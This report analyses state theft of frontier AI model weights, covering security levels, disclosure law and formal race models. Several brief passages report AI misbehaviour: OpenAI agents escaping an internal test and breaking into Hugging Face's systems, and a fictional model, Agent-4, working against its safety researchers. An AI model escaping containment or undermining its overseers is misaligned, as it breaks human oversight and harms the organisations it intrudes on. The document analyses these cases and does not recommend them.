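# Revealing a State Theft of Frontier AI Weights: Effects on the AI Race

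## Stolen model weights and who learns of the theft

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. In a state theft of frontier weights, a government, or someone acting on its behalf, takes the weights of one of the most capable models of the time from its developer, whether or not the model has been released. In most writing on the subject, the victim is an American company and the thief is China. China has long denied engaging in cyberespionage.

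A victim that discovers such a theft has to decide whether to tell the public or only the government and perhaps a few others. The choice affects more than the victim's reputation, because AI developers and the states behind them are already racing, and each goes faster or takes more risk when it fears falling behind. News of a theft can change which of them have that fear and how strongly they feel it.

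### What the thief has and what it still lacks

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US policy research organization. It argues for guarding the weights above everything else, mostly because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or under $5,000 for a billion tokens. Models and prices have changed a great deal since, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

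Besides computing power, the thief needs the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training sets the weights. This is a small obstacle because the architecture is much less information than the weights, many more employees know it, and RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the weights. With the weights, the architecture and enough computing power, the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access or get the copy back.

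A developer whose model weights are stolen may not know that a copy exists. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced attacker can break in, copy the weights and leave without altering the original file.

The thief still lacks several things, including computing power at scale. A few analysts can use a stolen model cheaply, but a state that wants millions of copies working on software or research needs data centers full of advanced chips. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled chips, but that Beijing was holding back legal purchases to protect its own chip industry, even if that meant shortages.

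Know-how is harder to steal. Lohn's example is the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which is difficult to build even from stolen designs and takes decades of experience to keep running. The comparison only partly fits weights, because a stolen model is more like a working machine than a blueprint. The thief can use it immediately but does not gain the skill to train the next one.

The thief can adapt its copy but doesn't get the developer's later improvements, and at the present pace of releases a copy becomes dated within months. The value of a theft therefore depends heavily on which model the thief takes. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the real danger lies in models that companies are still developing or using internally. Lohn adds that a rival can try out a public model but has to steal a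 withheld one to learn what it can do, which gives it another motive for theft.

### Neither distillation nor stolen methods

Much of what Washington called theft in 2026 was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without taking its weights. The imitator needs its own model, has to pay for the training, and has to send the victim many queries, which the victim may notice.

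In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Three US security agencies also made an accusation of distillation in September, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation is sometimes labelled theft, as in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that Lohn discusses as a response to it. Lohn also told the commission that it is uncertain whether distillation breaks US law on computer crime, copyright or economic espionage. Breaking into a company's servers and copying its model weights is clearly illegal. The distillation disputes are useful evidence of how governments behave once they accuse each other, but much less useful for judging what a thief gains.

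Developers also guard their algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve training. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that nobody can isolate these insights in a single file. They sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A rival that obtains them can keep training better models, though it must pay for the training, while a rival that steals weights gets a finished model without the know-how used to make it. If a government announces a "theft of AI" without saying which of these was stolen, everyone else has to guess how far the thief has advanced.

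### How well the leading developers guard their weights

RAND grades protection by the kind of attacker that a system can hold off:

- Level 1 can likely thwart amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- Level 2 can likely thwart most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- Level 3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders, for instance a disgruntled employee.
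- Level 4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the sort that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred times a year.
- Level 5 could plausibly thwart most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 unattainable with existing means. The experts it interviewed disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought level 3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. A first revision of a standard for level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

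On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Reuters summarized the report but could not verify it (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post). Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied the two developers' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

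Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair with respect to the exact grade, but it does little to weaken the conclusion, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already put sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods "out of scope" for its safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets that standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports both the objection and the admission.

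Developers haven't fixed their weak security partly because doing so could slow the work of building models. The measures Rosen listed include cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. The race that makes the weights worth stealing therefore also discourages developers from securing them.

### Has it happened?

As of December 5, 2026, no government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The closest known cases are two leaks that nobody has tied to a state. RAND counts one certain case and one arguable one in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

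Around the end of September 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for data on every known attempt by a hostile actor to obtain their weights. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported the letter in *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026) and described direct theft of complete weights as still relatively rare. That suggests some thefts have happened, although there is no public example. The wording may just be loose.

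Silence about a theft is weak evidence of whether one happened. A careful thief leaves the original weights in place, so the victim may not have noticed, and a victim that did notice may have told only officials. It is also unclear whether officials would have detected a theft themselves. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

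### Who may know

The thief knows about the theft, but the thief may be a single intelligence service that has not told its own country's AI companies where a useful model came from. That service may also not know whether the victim has noticed.

A company whose model weights have been stolen may not know about the theft, or it may know that someone took a copy but not who has it. Its government may learn of the theft from the company, or may discover it first by spying on the rival state. The company and its government have ways to talk privately. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, notes that a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) sits on OpenAI's board and that a two-time deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic.

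Rival developers have an interest in learning of a theft, since whoever stole from one lab has probably tried the others. Lohn wants the government to coordinate the sharing of threat information among developers and with the intelligence agencies. If that works, several companies will learn of a theft at any one of them. Allied governments may find out through intelligence channels or from the press.

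The public is usually the last to learn of a theft and is told less about it. For instance, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published its November joint report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex, so officials and voters now have different versions of the findings.

### How the public finds out

A company can disclose a breach itself, sometimes before anyone knows who was responsible. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents, which had escaped from an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident. If the intruder had been a foreign intelligence service, identifying it might have taken months, and people would have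 speculated about who was responsible in the meantime.

A government can also announce a theft without naming the thief, which confirms the loss and leaves room for private talks. In a formal attribution, officials go further and name a state, or companies and people they link to it, as the US agencies did over distillation in September. The accused then has to answer, and the accuser's own voters may expect a response.

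A theft can also become public in ways the victim doesn't control. Officials talk to reporters. On the same day as the Financial Times report, The New York Times cited US officials in reporting that hackers with suspected ties to China had breached sensitive CIA and FBI networks. A security firm can find traces of a theft, or a researcher can recognize a familiar model under a new name. In the Mistral case, a copy was already circulating online when the chief executive confirmed where it had come from. The thief could also publish the weights. A government that plans to keep a theft secret may therefore lose the choice of when and how the story comes out.

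### What the law makes a company report

Current law might not require a developer to report the theft. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the definition's four categories require harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. Theft of the weights by a foreign state seems to fit none of these if the stolen model has not yet hurt anyone. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to add model theft to the definition, even when no harm has followed.

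Where reporting is required, the report has to include little more than a date and a brief summary. In California, it goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts it from public-records requests.

The European Union's rules come closer to covering theft itself. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious security breach and gives providers five days to report it. An American developer that has signed the code could therefore have to report a theft to the EU that it does not have to report to California, at least if the model is on the European market. That report is also confidential, though Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the EU share such information with non-EU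 countries under confidentiality agreements.

So these laws would at most get a company to tell a government office about a theft. Disclosures to investors, by contrast, are public, and Anthropic has had shareholders to inform since it listed in November 2026. No case has yet tested whether a company would treat the silent copying of its weights as something it must disclose to investors, when the government might ask it not to.

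The thief, the company, two or three governments and several competing labs can therefore all know about a theft while the public does not. Even then, the company can tighten its security, its government can retaliate in secret, and the other labs can revise their guesses about who is ahead. The remaining question is how the race changes when the public also learns of the theft.

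## What the theft changes before the public knows

A theft of frontier weights can change the race in three ways, which discussions often conflate. The stolen copy moves the thief closer to the front. Officials and developers who learn of the theft react to it, whether or not anyone else knows. If the news reaches voters, investors and foreign governments, they react too. Only what happens because the news became public is an effect of public revelation. To measure that effect, one has to compare a publicized theft with the same theft known only to the company and its government. Comparing it to a world without the theft would wrongly count the theft's own damage as an effect of the announcement.

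A thief with enough computing power can use the stolen model for its own AI research even if the victim never notices the theft. The thief also escapes the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But an undetected theft doesn't change the victim's pace, because the victim still believes it has its old lead. The victim has a new reason to hurry once it learns of the theft, even if only through a private warning from an intelligence agency.

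In practice, the effects of confidential and public disclosure overlap. If a company tells the White House but not its competitors, the competitors may first hear of the theft from a public announcement. They would have responded in some of the same ways to a confidential briefing.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

One of the fuller accounts of a theft the public doesn't know about is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

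In the story, a leading American company called OpenBrain competes with a Chinese one called DeepCent. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research on better algorithms. The company decides not to release the model. According to the AI Futures Project, 200 company researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, not counting the Chinese spies among them. In February China steals the weights. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House.

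The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. They shut off most of the data centers' outside connections but keep the fast links between training sites, because slowing those would delay development too much. The president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to an isolated and well-defended site. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan. None of this requires announcing the theft. Outsiders could presumably see some of the military movements without knowing the reason.

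Even with the stolen weights, DeepCent is still advancing at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has too few chips. From then on, it has to train its own models. It is two months behind OpenBrain, down from about six in mid-2026. The theft explains some of that change, although spies had also been passing on algorithmic secrets.

That two-month gap soon affects a decision about safety. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company to stop using it. The company's leaders worry that a pause would give China the lead. In one of the scenario's two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The theft helps defeat the pause even though the public has not heard about it, because the people making the decision know how close China is.

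The public's first shock comes in October and concerns Agent-4 rather than the theft. A whistleblower gives The New York Times the safety researchers' memo about the model. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause and the White House tightens its control over the company. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies respond that an arms race is under way and America has to win it. News of the theft would probably have made that argument more persuasive, but AI 2027 doesn't explore this.

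AI 2027 is useful as a worked example but weak as evidence. It describes its forecasts as much less grounded after 2026, and the theft happens soon after that. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had thought the timeline too fast, wrote a year later that many of the specific predictions looked "scarily close to our reality". That lends some support to the scenario's account of AI progress, but not yet to its account of how governments respond to a theft.

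According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project has also run a tabletop exercise more than 30 times, usually with 8 to 14 players. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China or another power invades Taiwan in some, and a few end in world war. Every run begins with China already holding the stolen weights, so without runs that begin differently, nobody can tell how much the theft caused these outcomes.

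### Does theft make rivals hurry?

The scenario assumes that theft intensifies the race. Others have disputed this, often on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI safety.

The argument for this view is that a lead gives a developer time to be careful. Suppose country A has a model that can do most AI research, and needs eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Country B has a fifth of A's computing power. If B steals the model, it will probably need about 40 months to get there. But both sides are guessing, and A can't rule out that B will get there in five months.

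Without the theft, B would first have to build an equivalent model, which would take at least another year, so A would have at least 17 months. A could give half its computing power to safety work, take roughly 16 months instead of eight, and still expect to finish first. It would also have an extra year to negotiate. After the theft, A can't be sure of winning even at full speed.

These numbers are invented, and five months is a very pessimistic guess for a country so short of chips. If A had a better idea of B's speed, it could safely slow down even after a theft. The argument also assumes that A knows or suspects that B has the model. A's officials and developers would therefore hurry because of what they know or suspect, whether or not the public learns of the theft.

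Jordan argues in *Hot Take* that better security could make the race worse, using two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can, could dominate everyone else, which is a strong reason to hurry. The leader's weak security may also calm the country that is behind, since it has less to fear from losing if it can soon copy the winner's model.

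Jordan also points out that states can probably already steal from the leading developers, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round with the stated aim of building AGI. This suggests that the risk of theft doesn't discourage investment much. One likely explanation is that investors don't regard a foreign intelligence service as a commercial competitor. It lacks the chips to serve the victim's customers, and the victim will probably have a better model within months. The argument that theft discourages investment is more plausible for governments, because they care more about relative power than about sales.

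The argument that theft discourages the victim also applies better to thefts that everyone expects to continue than to a single theft that the victim discovers. A government that catches one theft will try to prevent the next. If it succeeds, the victim is under pressure because its rival is closer behind, but winning is worth as much as before because the next model is hard to copy. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. If defending against a major state is close to hopeless, as some of the experts RAND interviewed believed, the discouragement could last longer.

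If weak security restrains spending on AI, revealing the theft publicly ought to strengthen that effect, because a theft can't deter investors who never hear about it. The restraint would probably be small, though, if the announcement came with a promise to tighten security at the labs.

### Does seeing a rival's model calm the thief?

Another argument is that theft can serve as a crude form of inspection. Two rivals may be level while each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each spends more in case it is behind, sees the other spending more, and takes that as a sign of danger, so both go faster than either wanted. Verified warhead counts can help nuclear powers out of this kind of spiral. Similarly, a state that steals its rival's best model can test it, and may find that the rival is less advanced than it had feared.

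The comparison has several problems. A country that steals another's model has the model, whereas counting another country's warheads doesn't provide any. A capable model can speed up the research that produces its successor, but a warhead does very little to help build the next one. A state that already has several thousand warheads gains little from more, while a state that holds a powerful model and declines to build on it could fall far behind.

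Inspecting the stolen model might not reassure the thief, and will alarm it if it had underestimated its rival. Defenders of the comparison reply that states can also overestimate their rivals, and that computing power may matter more than weights, so both sides could hold the same model without much change in who is ahead. This is a fair reply, but if computing power does matter more, the other effects people attribute to the theft are also smaller.

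The bigger difficulty is that only the thief gains information. The victim learns nothing about the thief's own models and now has to wonder what the thief has built with the copy. Even the thief sees only one model, as it was when it was copied. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership has a stolen copy of Agent-2 and a spy's account of its successors, and by August it is discussing emergency plans more urgently than the Americans are.

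Rivals could instead show each other their models openly. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes requiring any lab that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at other labs, so that no lab gains a private advantage from it. The paper acknowledges that a lab might cheat by offering a weakened version, and that this problem would have to be solved. It also acknowledges that the rule would probably speed up total progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. Stealing a model can likewise help a thief that has fallen behind to rejoin the race.

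The AI Futures Project has moved some way towards openness. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would have the United States and China publish nearly all their AI algorithms under a verified agreement, because companies have little reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thought this was overstated, since whoever moves first would still have an advantage. The *Transparency Plan* would still protect the weights against theft by states, on the grounds that a leak would greatly accelerate secret projects. Mutual openness can also have drawbacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a formal model in which better detection can tempt a developer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too.

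The more convincing arguments for openness involve both sides seeing each other's work, usually under an agreement. A theft gives the victim no view of the thief's work and no agreement, so these arguments give little reason to think the theft would slow the race.

### What a Chinese thief would gain

Lohn told the US commission that the United States and China may have different goals, although the discussion so far has assumed that they share one. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, including systems that can improve themselves, while China is trying to get its models widely used. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many uses and cheap to develop, which undercuts American companies and reduces the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier.

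Lohn warns against assuming that Chinese leaders share the American fixation on frontier AI. They block American AI services in China. They may also fear depending on foreign technology that they could lose access to in a crisis, and they know that a model can reflect its designers' worldview or contain a hidden trigger.

A stolen frontier model doesn't fit that strategy well. China could hardly give it away without revealing the theft, and running it for large numbers of users would take scarce chips. Officials would also have to trust a model that an American company had trained. The more likely uses are narrower. Chinese agencies could use it to find software vulnerabilities, and Chinese companies could use its outputs to improve the cheap models they already release. Better cheap models would help China compete for users without visibly jumping to the frontier.

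Estimates of how much copying helps China differ. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* credits talent, loopholes in chip export controls and large-scale distillation for keeping Chinese models close to American ones, which suggests that copying helps a lot. Anthropic competes with the labs it describes and wants tighter controls on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and that each country soon picks up or steals most of the other's advances.

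Both accounts stress America's advantage in computing power, which a theft of weights leaves intact. Lohn estimated in April that Chinese models tended to trail the leading American ones by about six months. If so, stealing a current model might gain China about that much time, after which its chip shortage would start to reopen the gap. Stealing an unreleased model would gain it more time.

China's aims may also be shifting. Lohn thought its reasons for stealing AI had been limited until recently, but were growing because the best models had begun to offer a real advantage in hacking. Officials in Washington who discover a theft can't easily tell whether China wants reach or the lead, and they may well assume it wants the lead. If they respond by speeding up American development, Chinese leaders who had been content with reach will have more reason to compete at the frontier.

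## How knowledge of a rival's capability changes safety in race models

How carefully a leader develops AI depends partly on how close it thinks its rival is. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of races in which going faster means taking more risk. Several compare rivals who know each other's capability with rivals who don't. None of the models includes a theft of weights, but they are useful here because a theft changes both the gap between rivals and what each side knows about that gap.

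### The original model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses how much safety to aim for. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

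Teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. In the version of the model restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's victory as just as bad as a disaster.

*Racing to the precipice* found that more teams and more enmity between them can make a race more dangerous. More surprisingly, it found that teams may also take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. Later work found that this holds only under some conditions. If it always held, it would be a strong argument for keeping quiet about a theft that brought a rival closer.

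### Adding luck to the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the basic structure but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state has a capability *x*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is *x* − *s*, so full safety lowers performance by one unit.

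A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 1 minus enmity if its rival does. Both states get 0 if there is a disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, a state whose rival wins safely gets 0.1, only slightly more than it would get from a disaster.

Performance then determines the odds of winning through a logistic contest function:

probability that state 1 wins = e^(*m* × performance₁) / [e^(*m* × performance₁) + e^(*m* × performance₂)]

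The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the better performer wins. A state that performs better by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. In the limit of infinite *m*, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations:

- With no information, neither state knows even its own capability.
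- With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's.
- With public information, each state knows both.

Information is "public" in this model when both racing states know it, even if nobody else does. A secret intelligence briefing that told each side the other's capability would count. So the model mostly describes what happens when a leader learns of a theft, by whatever route, and only indirectly what happens when everyone does.

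The no-information case is always at least as safe as the private-information case. A state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners on safety would help, so it cuts fewer. This result matters little for stolen weights, since AI developers have a fair idea of how good their own models are.

The relevant comparison for a theft is between private and public information. With private information, a state knows only its own capability and must judge its chances from that. A strong state assumes it is probably ahead and can be careful. A weak state assumes it is probably behind and skimps on safety, even when its rival is just as weak or so strong that skimping won't help it win.

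When states' capabilities are public, safety depends on the size of the gap between them. If the gap is large, the follower can see that cutting corners is unlikely to win the race, and the leader can see that it has room to be careful, so both feel less pressure to cut safety. If the gap is small, each state can see that slightly less safety might decide the race and knows that its rival sees this too, so both cut deeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of knowing that a rival is close with the American reaction to Sputnik, and the danger of not knowing a rival's capability with the American missile build-up against a Soviet lead that did not exist. They chose these cases to show how the model works, so the cases do not test it.

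### A worked example

The arithmetic is simplest when *m* is extremely large, because the better performer then always wins. In that case, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

This formula follows from how much safety the follower would give up to win. The follower's payoff is its own safety level if it wins and (1 − enmity) times the leader's if it loses. It is therefore willing to cut its safety to (1 − enmity) times the leader's, but below that it would rather lose. To stay ahead of a follower that has cut this far, the leader must keep the difference between their safety levels no larger than the gap in their capabilities. That difference is enmity times the leader's safety, so the most safety the leader can choose and still stay ahead is the gap divided by enmity.

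With enmity at 0.9, the results are:

| Known gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |

If a theft raises the follower's capability from 0.2 to 0.7 while the leader's stays at 0.8, and both sides know it, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The leader then cuts its safety from 0.67 to 0.11, because a careful leader would now lose, and the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 89%.

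These probabilities are not forecasts, because they assume that enmity is close to its maximum and that luck plays no part, and the units of capability don't correspond to anything anyone has measured in AI.

### When knowing is safer than not knowing

The table covers one pair of states at a time. Judging whether information makes races more dangerous in general requires averaging over all the pairs that might face each other, some far apart in capability and some close. The result depends on *m*.

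For an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6, and less risky when *m* is below that.

The flip happens because rivals that know they are close quickly become more cautious as luck matters more. When the race is very decisive, two nearly equal states that know they are equal can each win by cutting safety slightly more than the other, so both cut almost all of it. Once luck matters more, the same cut raises the chance of winning only slightly and no longer seems worth the risk. With private information, most of the danger comes from weak states that win against other weak states. They don't know that the race is close, so a change in *m* affects their choices much less.

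The ranking also depends on how widely capabilities are spread. According to the published paper, public information is riskier in an infinitely decisive race if the maximum capability exceeds [(enmity + 1)³ + enmity²] / (3 × enmity). At an enmity of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.84.

At this enmity, any spread above 2.84 is enough to make public information riskier, but that threshold looks stricter than necessary. The spread in the paper's figure is only 1.44, yet public information is already riskier there once *m* passes 6. Calculated directly from the model's formulas for an infinitely decisive race, the two risks are equal, at roughly 49% each, when the spread is about 1.44, or half the threshold. Public information is slightly safer at a spread of 1 (63% risk against 65%) and clearly more dangerous at 2.84 (28% against 15%).

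Both risks fall as the spread of capabilities grows, because dangerous pairings become rarer, but the risk under private information falls faster. Under public information, the dangerous pairs are states close together in capability, and doubling the spread makes them about half as common. Under private information, the dangerous pairs are those in which both states are weak, and the same doubling makes them about a quarter as common.

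Nobody has measured decisiveness or spread for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one or a race is near its end, and low in a new field where nobody knows what will work. Frontier AI in late 2026 looks closer to the first case, since developers are improving methods they already know are productive. Several of them have also stayed within months of each other, which would be unlikely if luck dominated the race. If decisiveness is high, telling a leader that its rival has nearly caught up is dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make states take risks that the technology doesn't justify, and people inside a race are poorly placed to tell hype from real progress.

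### What a theft would do in this model

The formula treats capability as one number that includes everything a state brings to the race, and stolen weights are only part of that. A state that steals weights but is short of chips gains less than news of the theft suggests, and whoever announces the theft may not mention this.

Suppose the theft in the example narrows the gap only from 0.6 to 0.4, because the thief can't run the model on a large scale. A leader that understands this lowers its safety from 0.67 to 0.44. A leader that hears only that the rival "has our best model", and takes the gap to be 0.1, lowers its safety to 0.11. Most of the second leader's reduction comes from the exaggeration rather than the theft. Evidence that a rival had to steal an old model to keep up might also reassure officials who had feared it was level, and so raise safety.

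Publicity may also increase enmity. If the victim's government already knows about the theft, a public announcement doesn't change its estimate of the gap, but public anger could make losing to that rival seem worse. At a gap of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.33. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep enmity separate from information, so the link between the two is an inference, but it is the clearest way for publicity to affect safety in their model once both governments know about the theft.

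They also consider a race in which the loser's safety matters, because both states run dangerous tests along the way. Safety then falls in their simulations, since each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. A theft could make the loser's safety matter more, because a thief that runs and modifies a powerful stolen model can cause an accident even if it never takes the lead.

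However, a smaller gap can sometimes reduce danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower may gamble on an unsafe deployment to get ahead. If it catches up, it no longer needs the gamble, and the shared risk falls. If the hostility is only moderate, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back from unsafe deployment unless it catches up.

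A theft that left a hostile rival just behind could therefore be worse than one that brought it level. This conflicts with the worked example, in which danger keeps rising as the gap approaches zero. The results differ because of who takes the extra risk, a leader protecting a thin lead or a follower with little to lose. Officials would need to know which they were facing, and they couldn't determine that from the size of the gap alone.

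### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can do this.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely the further the leader goes past it. In the simplest form of pacing, both firms advance together at speed *g*.

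A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Three regions follow:

- **Racing only.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behavior, while lasting joint pacing is not. The extra profit from racing outweighs the danger.
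- **Racing or pacing.** Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, either can be an equilibrium. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race as well.
- **Pacing only.** Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

One of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, near the top of the middle region. A firm with a small lead could slow until its rival catches up, then race again. If the rival races throughout, this earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. Slowing earns about 1.5% less, which is enough to keep both firms racing toward a disaster that both would prefer to avoid.

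In this middle region, two developers can keep pacing if each trusts the other to do so, but they can also end up racing if each expects the other to race. A revealed theft might move them from pacing to racing by convincing the victim that its rival doesn't intend to slow down, even if the stolen model adds little to the rival's capability. The race model doesn't explain how firms form expectations, so it can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

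Fudenberg and Koh then add hidden progress by assuming that a firm's internal models become visible to its rival, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a delay. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the length of the delay. If safety research moves at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival responds.

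Pacing cannot work at low risk, however quickly rivals discover cheating, but at high risk it can survive any delay in discovery. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is below a certain limit, because cheating is more profitable the longer it stays secret. Racing remains possible whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

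A thief that secretly runs a stolen frontier model resembles the cheater, since it has capability that its rival can't see. In the model's intermediate region, firms keep pacing because each knows that if it is caught cheating, the other will start racing permanently. This is awkward for a government deciding what to do about a theft, because the threat of discovery sustains restraint only until a cheater is caught. Only the rival developer has to find out, though, so a confidential warning would have the same effect as a headline. Fudenberg and Koh also write about profit-seeking firms, and suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China.

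*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines trust more directly. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and each firm may suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may both stop at once or both race to the end. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A developer that caught a rival stealing its most valuable model would presumably trust that rival less, and a public accusation might lower the trust of other developers who had not been told of the theft.

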